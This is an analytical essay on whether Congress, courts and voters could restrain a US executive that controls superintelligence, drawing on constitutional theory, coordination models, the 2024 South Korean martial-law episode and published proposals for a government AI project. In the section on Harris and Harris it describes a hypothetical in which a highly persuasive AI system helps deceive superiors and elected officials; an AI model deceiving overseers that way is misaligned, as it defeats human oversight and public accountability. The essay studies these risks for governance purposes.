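# Can legislatures, courts and elections constrain an executive that controls superintelligence?

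## What would it mean for one branch of government to control superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, from scientific research to military planning. Nobody has built it yet. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI of every kind, which is broader than the meaning used here.) Private companies develop the most advanced AI in the United States, but politicians and writers have begun to argue over whether the state should take a share in that work or take it over. If the state took over, someone in government would have to decide what the systems were for and whose instructions they followed. That person would almost certainly belong to the executive, the branch that carries out the law and commands the armed forces. In the United States, the executive is the president and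 the agencies under the president.

Constitutions exist in large part to restrain the executive. A legislature can refuse to fund it, a court can rule its acts unlawful, and voters can replace its leader. It is unclear whether those restraints would still hold against an executive that controls superintelligence.

### The branches and their checks

The US Constitution divides power among three branches. Congress makes the laws, the executive carries them out, and the courts settle disputes about what the law requires. A constitutional check is a power that lets one branch, or the voters, block, undo or punish what another branch does.

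Congress has most of these powers. It can pass a law that forbids the executive to do something, but if the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. The executive may lawfully spend only what Congress has appropriated. Congressional committees can investigate the executive by summoning officials and demanding documents. The House of Representatives can impeach a president, or bring formal charges, by a simple majority. The Senate can then convict and remove the president by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so.

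The courts' main check is judicial review, the power to set aside a law or an executive act that conflicts with the Constitution. Judges can also stop an executive act that breaks an ordinary law. But they can act only after someone harmed brings a case, and that person must know enough about the act to describe it. Voters have the least precise check, which is to elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, and the president every four.

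In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, members of parliament can dismiss the whole government by a simple majority, for any reason or none, which is a much lower threshold than impeachment requires. But the prime minister normally leads the majority party, so members are less inclined to obstruct or investigate the government between such votes. A dismissal also takes effect only if soldiers and civil servants stop obeying the old prime minister and start obeying the new one, much as they must after an American election.

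Any of these powers can remain legally valid after it has stopped working. Suppose Congress cuts off the money for an AI project and the president pays for it from another account. The law is still in force, but the project continues. Congress then lacks enforcement capacity, meaning the people, money, information and force needed to carry out a decision against someone who resists it. When the executive controls superintelligence, a check works only if using it can still change what the executive does.

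Checks also differ from rules that the executive writes for itself. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives autonomous weapons as an example. In the United States, the only rule specific to them is a Pentagon directive, which the department could rescind at any time. The directive may well be a good one, but no other branch controls it.

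### Why the executive would hold the project

The law partly determines which branch could control superintelligence. Congress can create an agency, fund it and write its rules, but it cannot run the agency afterwards. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give an official whom it can remove the power to execute the laws. Courts have no staff or mandate for managing a research programme. The best-known American decision to take a dangerous technology away from the military, the McMahon Act of 1946, still kept it inside the executive. The act moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission whose members the president appointed.

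The practical reasons to expect the executive to control superintelligence are stronger. A state that took over superintelligence would probably do so for national security, and the executive has the soldiers who would guard the data centres, the intelligence agencies that would watch for theft, and the departments that would use it first. Forethought expects governments to deploy the most capable AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement, where they hold exclusive powers.

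The executive can also keep secrets, which may matter most for the other branches. Presidents set most classification rules by executive order, so the executive largely decides who learns what a secret project is doing, or that it exists. Legislators cannot ask about a system they do not know about, and a person harmed by it may have no way to prove it in court. Forethought notes that oversight in these fields is already thin because much of the activity is classified and legislatures often lack access and capacity. The companies that supply the AI cannot fill this gap either, because their government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning they keep no record of what officials asked the system to do.

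### Four degrees of control

"Control" covers several arrangements that leave the executive with very different amounts of power.

The loosest form of control is purchase by contract. An agency buys the use of a model as it might buy software, while the company decides what to train, sells to other customers and can set terms of use. Agencies already do this routinely, and not only for office work. According to Forethought, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. The company's terms are an obstacle only if it is in a position to insist on them, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War has gone to court.

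Privileged early access lets the executive use a model before almost anyone else. President Trump set up such an arrangement on 2 June 2026 by executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic spying service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A classified process for measuring how well a model can attack or defend computer systems informs that decision. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps them choose. Google, Microsoft and xAI have separately agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluation by a centre in the Commerce Department, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI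 to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

The scheme in the June order is voluntary, and the text expressly bars officials from making it a compulsory licence, but it is less clear how voluntary it is for companies in practice. A month later, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT 5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. Export controls had also held up Anthropic's Claude models until the government lifted them after intense negotiations. A company that needs such permissions is badly placed to refuse a request. The order's unequal access to models matters more for the balance between the branches. Intelligence and defence officials can get a month's head start with the strongest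 models, but nothing in the text gives Congress or the courts the same.

Owning part of a company brings shareholder votes and perhaps seats on its board. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counts more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired stakes since 2025, including 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* lists the legal routes: the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act on semiconductor manufacturing, and the conversion of government loans into shares. Congress had already granted these powers, so the executive could become a part-owner without a new vote. Stakes in AI companies may be harder to acquire. In mid-2026 OpenAI proposed that it and its rivals each give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund, a stake worth about $42.6 billion in OpenAI's case. CNN reported that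 a deal of that size would probably need an act of Congress, and Congress appears not to have passed one by early December.

The strongest form of control is full direction, in which the executive decides what to train, which computers to use, who may use the result and which instructions it must follow. The project is then fully government-run, whoever owns the shares. A state could own half of a company and leave its managers alone, or own none of it and direct everything through compulsion or an exclusive contract. Under looser arrangements, a company with its own lawyers, engineers and customers still stands between the president and the model. Full direction matters because it removes that outsider, so that everyone who builds or runs the system works, directly or indirectly, for the president.

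### The United States in December 2026

The United States government has contracts with AI companies and early access to their models, and it often buys shares in companies. It does not run its own project to build superintelligence, although official language can suggest otherwise.

The closest parallel in form is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a science programme that joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met officials about it in December 2025. The mission aims to bring AI into government science, and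 the companies still build their own models and decide when to train the next one.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use and asked Congress to put the new name into law. The order did not change the technology itself. On the same day, Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee to which all of these report.

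Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump compared this accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". The comparison is weak because a constitution sets up bodies that can overrule one another, whereas the accord creates no new legal requirement and leaves the companies to police themselves, with a vague mention of later "laws or regulations". Even if every company kept every promise in it, the accord would not limit what the executive does with the models it uses.

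A later step points towards closer central management. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A coordinating group is far from a takeover, but the White House chose the head of intelligence to lead it, which fits the expectation that a government-run project would develop in the most secretive part of the executive.

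### The argument over public ownership

State ownership of AI companies, once a marginal idea, reached Congress in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that the federal government could then use its votes and an equal share of board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs, and in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get no rescue in exchange. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's chief AI adviser, opposes Sanders's proposal in a post quoted at length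 in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). Sacks fears a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch Americans en masse and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, rejects both outright ownership and the softer "partnerships" that Trump favours. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that either would replace competition with political decisions and endanger free speech.

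Most of this debate sets "the government" against "the companies" and tends to overlook which part of the government would be in charge. Ackerman objects that AI firms are embedding themselves in the security state. But the security state answers to the president, and confiscated firms would too, unless Congress legislated otherwise. Sacks's warning is more apt, since mass surveillance and conditional benefits are things an executive does.

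Sanders's bill tries to divide the power. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent seven-member commission would cast the public's votes. Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would nominate from it, and the Senate would confirm the nominees. This gives the legislature two chances to keep out a president's loyalists. After that, the commissioners' independence depends on whether the president can dismiss them.

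## Why do executives obey legislatures, courts and voters today?

A law that protects a commissioner from dismissal, like every other check on the president, works only if the president obeys it. It is not obvious why presidents comply, because in most disputes they could ignore Congress or the courts. The American president commands about 1.3 million active-duty troops, while Congress and the Supreme Court have small police forces that guard their own buildings.

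### Madison's doubt about paper limits

Americans argued about this problem before their Constitution took effect, most famously in the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that it was not enough to write down the limits of each branch and "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He cited states that had tried this. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, yet its legislature decided disputes that belonged to the courts and made a habit of directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, a council that looked for breaches of the state constitution found that legislators had violated the right to jury trial and altered judges' salaries that were supposed to stay fixed.

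In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that the people who run each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who enjoys controlling the budget, for example, has a personal reason to fight a president who spends without Congress's permission. Madison still considered voters the main control on government and rivalry between the branches an extra precaution.

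In Madison's examples, the legislature is the branch that oversteps. He expected the danger in a republic to come from the legislature, because the executive had narrow powers and a short term, and any attempt by it to seize more power would be easy to see. He wanted to weaken the legislature by splitting it into two chambers, and he thought the executive might need strengthening. His design was therefore meant mainly to restrain the legislature, although people now quote him against presidents and count on his design to restrain them.

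Courts were weak from the start. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that the executive "holds the sword of the community" and the legislature commands the purse, while judges have neither and depend on the executive to enforce their judgments. He meant this as reassurance that courts could not endanger liberty on their own, so it was safe to give judges their posts for life. But it also means that a court needs the executive's cooperation even when it rules against the executive.

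### Why the powerful keep rules that hurt them

The law professor Daryl Levinson argues in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that Madison's answer has two gaps. Madison assumed that officials gain personally when their branch gains power, but most do not. Members of Congress win re-election by delivering what their voters want, and a strong president of their own party may deliver it faster than a strong Congress would. Madison also assumed that the structure of government would hold. If a president can ignore a clause that protects free speech, it is unclear why the president could not also ignore the clauses that give Congress its powers. Courts do not fill this gap, because we would still need to explain why people who command soldiers obey judges.

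Levinson argues that powerful people obey an institution because they often gain more from keeping it than they lose from any one of its decisions. One gain is that institutions settle disputes. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, both parties cared intensely who won, but both also needed the country to have one president, so the loser had reason to accept the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore*. People also build careers and organisations around existing institutions. Lawyers, for example, have defended the courts' independence in several political fights, and their expertise would be worth much less if rulings stopped mattering.

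A party in power may also tolerate judges who obstruct it as a form of insurance, because those judges will obstruct its rivals later. When President Franklin Roosevelt tried to enlarge the Supreme Court in 1937, some people who supported his programme still opposed the plan because they feared a future president would use the same tactic against free speech. This reasoning works only while each side expects to lose power at some point. Levinson suggests that secure majorities attacked the Court after the Civil War and again in the 1930s partly because they did not expect to need it soon. An executive who believed that superintelligence would keep its side in office indefinitely would have even less reason to tolerate judges who obstruct it.

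The record of obedience also overstates how well courts can constrain presidents. Presidents appoint judges who broadly agree with them, and judges tend to avoid orders that a dominant coalition would refuse. In 2011, Levinson thought it nearly inconceivable that the Supreme Court would order an end to the war in Afghanistan, and expected other officials to defy or punish a court that tried. Past compliance is therefore fairly weak evidence that a president would obey a ruling that took away something he or she considered vital to national security, as control of superintelligence probably would be.

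Josh Chafetz, another law professor, replies that Levinson relies too heavily on self-interest. He thinks some people obey because they believe they have a moral duty to accept the community's decisions. That seems right for at least some officials, though it is hard to measure because dutiful and cautious officials behave alike until obeying goes against their interests. Whatever the mix of motives, it often fails to preserve a constitution or a democracy. Levinson cites research that puts the average life of a written constitution since 1789 at nineteen years. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, put the median life of a democracy at sixteen years.

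### Parties, public opinion and law

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that officials who are not loyal to their branch may still be loyal to their party. On their account, Congress competes with the president when the opposing party controls it, but the competition can nearly vanish when one party controls both branches. One party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, so the rivalry Madison relied on has been missing for much of American history.

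The big congressional investigations fit this pattern. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate inquiry, the Church Committee on domestic spying in 1975 and the Iran-Contra hearings. In each, a Democratic Congress investigated a Republican administration. Donald Trump's two impeachments later also came from a House controlled by the other party. In 2021 seven Republican senators voted to convict him, the most from a president's own party in any impeachment trial, but the 57 to 43 vote was still ten short of conviction.

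Gregory Elinson, who examined the Clinton and Trump impeachments and several large legislative fights, argues that Congress's ability to constrain a president depends on splits within parties as well as on which party is in control. Democrats held the House throughout 2019, but disagreements among them delayed the first Trump impeachment inquiry by months and narrowed the charges. A president may therefore be able to resist a hostile Congress just by dividing it.

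Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take a more radical view in *The Executive Unbound*, arguing that law and the separation of powers do little to restrain presidents, in emergencies or in ordinary times, and that most of the restraint comes from politics. *The Constitution in 2020* (Vermeule 2011), a short statement of the argument, borrows a comparison from the historian Thomas Macaulay. The Roman emperors kept republican forms but ruled through a standing army. England's Tudor monarchs faced weak legal checks too, but they knew that the nation would rise if they pushed it too far. In Vermeule's view, a president has a standing army, as the emperors did, but must fear an uprising, as the Tudors did, and has to win elections as well. He also thinks the administrative state helps to restrain the president who heads it, because it sustains a large class of secure, educated people with the time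 and money to scrutinise the executive and fund lawsuits against it.

Vermeule also offers a reason not to worry about tyranny, citing a finding by Adam Przeworski and colleagues that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000, in 1995 dollars, had become authoritarian. That finding is much less reassuring now, because Hungary and Turkey were both richer than that in the 2010s, when their elected leaders brought courts and much of the press under their influence.

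Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replies that law and politics work together to constrain the executive. On 25 September 2008, during the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to plead for legislation. It was an emergency, the subject was highly technical, and Paulson knew far more about it than Congress did. He would have had no reason to plead if law hardly mattered. Congress later attached conditions to military spending that stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Huq worries, however, that this combination of law and politics is becoming rarer.

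Huq's argument is stronger, but he does not explain how a rule with no force behind it adds anything to public anger. The economist's version of the problem provides an answer.

### Weingast's coordination model

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats the restraint of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple version, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power.

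1. The ruler decides whether to violate the rights of one group, for example by seizing its property.
2. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. Resistance has a price, and a group pays it whether or not the effort succeeds.
3. If both groups resist, the violation fails and the ruler loses power.
4. If only one resists, the ruler survives and the resisters have paid for nothing.

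A group will therefore resist only if it expects the other to join. This leaves two situations that can each last a long time, even under the same written constitution. In the first, each group expects the other to resist, so the ruler keeps to the limits and neither has to act. In the second, neither group expects the other to resist, so neither does, and the ruler takes what he likes.

Two things make it hard for groups of citizens to resist a ruler together. The ruler can take from one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then has a reason not to object. People may also disagree in good faith about what counts as a violation. If half the country thinks an emergency decree is lawful, the other half cannot count on its help in resisting it.

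A clear legal rule, or a court ruling that everybody hears about, lets each person predict what others will regard as going too far. England after 1688 is one of Weingast's cases. James II had alienated both of the country's main political factions. After removing him, they agreed on a list of acts that no monarch could commit, so a future king who committed one would face both factions together. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that ordinary people can punish a wrongdoer without a central enforcer by withdrawing their cooperation, but that they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. Such a standard works best if it is clear, stable, public and the same for everyone.

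The model also explains why an executive might obey a court that has no force to use against him. President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 and gave them back when the Supreme Court ruled against him. From the ruling, officials, steel companies and voters learned that the others now had the same reason to regard the seizure as illegal. Those in power obey a self-enforcing constitution because they would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, mostly because people would stop cooperating with them.

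### A worked example

Some invented numbers, which are not Weingast's, show how sharply the outcome can change. Suppose that overreach gains the ruler 3 if it succeeds and costs the ruler 12 if resistance defeats it, since a failed attempt may end in removal and prison. Call the chance that resistance succeeds *p*. If people resist, the ruler can expect

3 × (1 − *p*) − 12 × *p* = 3 − 15*p*.

This is negative when *p* is above 0.2, so even a fairly modest chance of defeat makes overreach a bad bet.

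Resisters lose 1 through job losses, arrests or injuries, whether or not they succeed, and win back 3 if they do. If *p* is the probability of success, their expected gain is 3*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one third.

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Resisters' expected result | Ruler's expected result if people resist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.4 | −9 | People would resist, so the ruler holds back |
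| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | Nobody resists, and the ruler gains 3 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | +1.5 | Nobody resists, and the ruler gains 3 |

If resistance has a 0.8 chance of succeeding (*p* = 0.8), the ruler would be foolish to overreach. If *p* falls to 0.1, the ruler gains from overreaching even when people resist, and people have no reason to resist. The constitution is the same in both cases, and the courts and election calendar may be too.

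In the middle row, where *p* is 0.25, a ruler who expected resistance would hold back, but people expect to be worse off if they resist, so they stay at home. As *p* falls, protection therefore disappears at one third, before *p* reaches the ruler's threshold of 0.2. A harsher penalty for the ruler would not fix this. If the ruler lost 27 instead of 12 when defeated, the ruler's threshold would drop to 0.1, but the resisters' expected gains and losses would not change and they would still stay at home. Reducing the resisters' losses would help more. If people lost 0.5 instead of 1 by acting, perhaps because the law protected officials who refused unlawful orders, they would resist whenever *p* was above one sixth.

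The example is too simple because it treats *p* as fixed. The chance of success depends on how many people join, and people join when they think others will. A small piece of news can shift expectations a lot in either direction within hours.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials. At about 10.25 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on live television. This was an attempted self-coup, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes more power. From 11 p.m., a military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

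South Korea's constitution gave people an unusually clear standard for judging President Yoon's declaration of martial law. It allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency. The military may then take special measures affecting the press, the executive and the courts, but the provision does not mention the legislature. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so it was easy to see, even without legal training, that the ban on the Assembly was aimed at that vote. The leader of Yoon's own party publicly called the declaration wrong within half an hour.

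Police sealed the Assembly's gates, let some members through and then closed the gates again, so others climbed the fence. Crowds gathered outside. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke windows to get into the main building, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about 1 a.m. the members present voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 151 votes needed. The opposition cast 172 of the votes and the president's party cast 18. The soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, but Yoon did not announce that he would comply until about 4.30 a.m.

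The vote could take place only because several officers had been slow or unwilling to act. Officers controlling the airspace over central Seoul refused the helicopters clearance three times because nobody would explain the flight, which delayed the special forces by about 40 minutes. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded those forces, testified that he did not carry out an order Yoon gave him by telephone to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order from his superior, asked him to reconsider, and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly's island. The soldiers already inside had rifles and faced office workers with fire extinguishers, but fired no shots.

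Removing Yoon took longer. An impeachment motion needed 200 of the Assembly's 300 members. On 7 December most of his party walked out, so only 195 members voted and the motion failed. A second motion passed on 14 December by 204 to 85, with votes from at least a dozen members of his party. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025 by 8 votes to 0. The judges said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly against martial law because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police did their work half-heartedly.

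This fits Weingast's account well. A clear rule made the violation plain, leading politicians on both sides quickly condemned it, and live broadcasts let everyone see that others were resisting. Korean commanders also had reason for caution because they knew that obedience might not protect them. In 1980 troops under martial law had killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju, and sixteen years later a court convicted the general who had led the country at the time.

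The episode also supports Levinson and Pildes's argument. The opposition had enough votes in the Assembly to end martial law on its own, but it could not impeach Yoon until some members of his party changed sides. A president whose party held a loyal majority would have faced neither vote, even if the constitution allowed both.

In January 2025, a few hundred people loyal to Yoon were enough to block a court's warrant for his arrest for twelve days. When investigators brought the valid warrant to his residence on 3 January, about 200 presidential guards and soldiers formed a human wall and turned them away after more than five hours. The investigators returned on 15 January with some 3,000 police, and this time most of the guards stood aside and the investigators arrested him.

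### What decides whether coups succeed

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. They counted attempts by soldiers or other elites to remove a sitting leader, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often self-coups fail, but the research on why those attempts fail is also relevant to self-coups.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in coup attempts in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014) and compared their accounts with records of coups around the world. He found that most soldiers cared less about the merits of a coup than about being on the winning side without firing on other soldiers, so each tried to guess what the rest would do. Plotters did well when they made success look certain, often by capturing a radio station and announcing that they already held power. Senior officers succeeded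 more often than junior ones, partly because they could use meetings and the chain of command to create the same impression before anyone had time to object. Popular support and superior numbers mattered less than one might expect.

Soldiers in Singh's account face much the same problem as citizens in Weingast's, with one difference that favours an incumbent. A soldier who carries on with normal duties during an ordinary coup is helping the government, but one who does so during a self-coup is obeying the person who is breaking the constitution. The Korean troops reached the Assembly by following routine orders, and the refusals came only near the end, when they were ordered to use violence against legislators.

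It is harder to say how often refusals decide the outcome. Commanders who refuse out of principle act the same way as those who refuse because they expect the plot to fail, and both have a reason to claim principle afterwards. Much of the evidence about the Korean officers comes from testimony by people who faced possible prosecution. It is reasonably good evidence of what they did, but weaker evidence of their motives.

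Dramatic cases can also mislead because they leave out gradual violations. Yoon's attempt was sudden, poorly prepared and televised. A leader who replaces commanders one at a time and stretches legal powers over several years may never create a single moment when everyone agrees that a violation has occurred, and so will not appear in lists of failed coups.

Two presidents of Peru tried to close Congress, thirty years apart. Alberto Fujimori did it on 5 April 1992 with the army's support. Members of Congress met in private, declared the presidency vacant and swore in the vice-president, but the army ignored them. Most Peruvians approved of what Fujimori had done. Pedro Castillo announced the same step on 7 December 2022. The armed forces and police declared that they would not support him, Congress removed him that day with 101 votes, and his own police escort drove him to a police station.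 The comparison is rough, because Fujimori was popular and Castillo was not, and the generals may have been following public opinion both times. Still, Congress's vote removed the president only when the army and police chose to treat it as binding, and an executive that could replace them with AI would no longer depend on that choice.

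## What do proposals and scenarios for a government-run project assume about checks?

In Peru, Congress's vote to remove a president took effect because soldiers and police went along with it. Anyone who proposes or imagines a government-run AI project also has to assume something about who would go along with whom. Four questions help identify those assumptions. Who gives the orders? What roles do Congress, the courts and voters have? Who outside the executive could enforce a decision against it? What happens if the executive refuses to comply?

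Most writers say who would be in charge of the project, and many mention Congress. Far fewer explain how anyone could enforce a decision against the project's leaders, or what would happen if the leaders ignored it. Some argue that the existing checks would work, and others that they would fail. The rest say little about the checks, so it is hard to tell which they expect.

### The argument that existing checks would hold

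Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, predicted later that year in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He imagines an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to an outright government purchase of the companies. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, their researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option.

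Aschenbrenner thinks that someone has to command superintelligence, and that an elected government would do it more safely than a chief executive or a non-profit board. The constitutions, courts and norms that restrain governments have lasted for centuries, he writes, whereas the arrangements that AI companies designed for themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days. Aschenbrenner calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions over untried schemes.

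He also argues, in reply to people who fear a state with that much power, that the US military could already seize control of the country or kill most of its civilians. Americans guard against this, he says, through law, and through habits such as generals refusing illegal orders, not by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a company. Voters cannot dismiss a chief executive, and a board that tries may fail, as OpenAI's did. But the argument doesn't show that anyone could restrain the government, and Aschenbrenner's reason for fearing companies undercuts his reason for trusting the state. He thinks the head of a private laboratory could overthrow the government, and he adds in a footnote that this person wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work. He also expects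 the project to transform the armed forces in a similar way, and thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and need replacing. Perhaps AI could then replace the officers who might refuse to help a president, just as it could replace the engineers who might refuse to help a chief executive.

In Aschenbrenner's proposal, Congress would fund the project, and he thinks it would probably have to be involved for the sake of checks and balances. He points out that Congress, and even the vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. To avoid a repeat, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. Senators could then reject an obvious loyalist, but they would vote before the official had done anything, and afterwards they could remove the official only through impeachment.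 Congress's power over funding may also weaken with time, because once it has paid for the data centres it has less left to withhold.

Allies might provide another check. Aschenbrenner would like a coalition of democracies to share the project, partly because its members could restrain one another. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic research and promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. The agreement formally gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, but it was a secret bargain between two executives. Most members of Congress had not heard of it when they passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which ended most of the cooperation. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

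Other parts of his plan would make outside checks harder to use. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders have to make life-or-death choices from ambiguous data, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. To keep out Chinese spies, he wants researchers to work in sealed facilities under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. He may be right about both, but a congressional committee usually learns of a problem when someone inside an agency talks, and it usually needs months to act.

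Near the end, Aschenbrenner asks how the project's checks and balances would work and admits that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out". His confidence therefore rests on the long record of American institutions, but he doesn't explain how they would stop a president who controlled the project and refused to obey them.

### A recommendation that takes the checks for granted

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body appointed by congressional leaders. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this as evidence that the case for a race was gaining influence in American politics, but adds that the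 case had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

Congress would create the programme and pay for it, but the commission proposed nothing that would help Congress control it afterwards. Its suggestions included giving the executive broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and having the defence secretary give the AI industry top priority for scarce supplies. Long contracts make sense for a project that needs power stations and chip factories, but they weaken the annual budget process, which normally gives Congress its best chance to refuse.

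The recommendation is a few lines long and does not mention courts, voters or a disobedient executive. The commission was writing to Congress about competition with China and probably assumed that the usual rules would apply, so the omission does not imply that it thought checks don't matter. But its model was a programme that most members of Congress funded without knowing what it was, which is the feature Aschenbrenner most wanted to avoid.

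### Two warnings that existing checks would fail

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national-security risks of AI. They spent a year asking more than 100 people, including constitutional lawyers, intelligence professionals and former special-forces soldiers, how a national superintelligence project could work and how it might go wrong. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that the Constitution has stood the test of time, but not that it will continue to. They argue that its mechanisms were not designed for power this extreme, and that the checks American democracy depends on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence".

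In one scenario, a political appointee with a four-year term happens to oversee the project and ends up with more power than any leader in history. The appointee might never need to defy anyone, because an AI system that was very good at persuasion could help deceive superiors and elected officials, or convince them that the project was doing the right thing. Congress would then not ask for anything the appointee didn't want to give, so it would have no refusal to respond to.

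Harris and Harris want the country to build a new chain of command before the project needs one, using the control of nuclear weapons as a guide. Operators could make some urgent decisions alone, within narrow limits, and would pass larger ones up to someone more democratically accountable. Several people might have to approve a major decision independently. Someone would also have to check the instructions that people gave the AI. This is harder than it is for nuclear weapons, because a missile crew chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while the user of a general AI system can ask for almost anything. If a system became persuasive enough, no team member would be allowed to consult it alone.

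The nuclear comparison helps less with constraining the president, which is the main concern here. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no member of Congress or judge has to agree. The codes and two-person rules confirm that an order is genuine and stop a junior officer from acting alone, but they do very little to stop a president from misusing the weapons. Harris and Harris say that no single person or group should be able to use superintelligence unchecked, so their project could not give the president the sole authority that the nuclear model does.

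They don't settle who would then have a say. They write that the project must ultimately answer to elected representatives, as the military answers to civilian leaders. But the military's civilian leaders are the president and the defence secretary, so the project could end up answering to the executive. They leave open how to keep the leadership accountable and how to remove someone who is compromised. They also want a way to halt development if oversight is about to fail, but they don't name anyone outside the project who could order the halt, or explain what would happen if its leaders carried on. Their chapter on the chain of command gives the courts no role.

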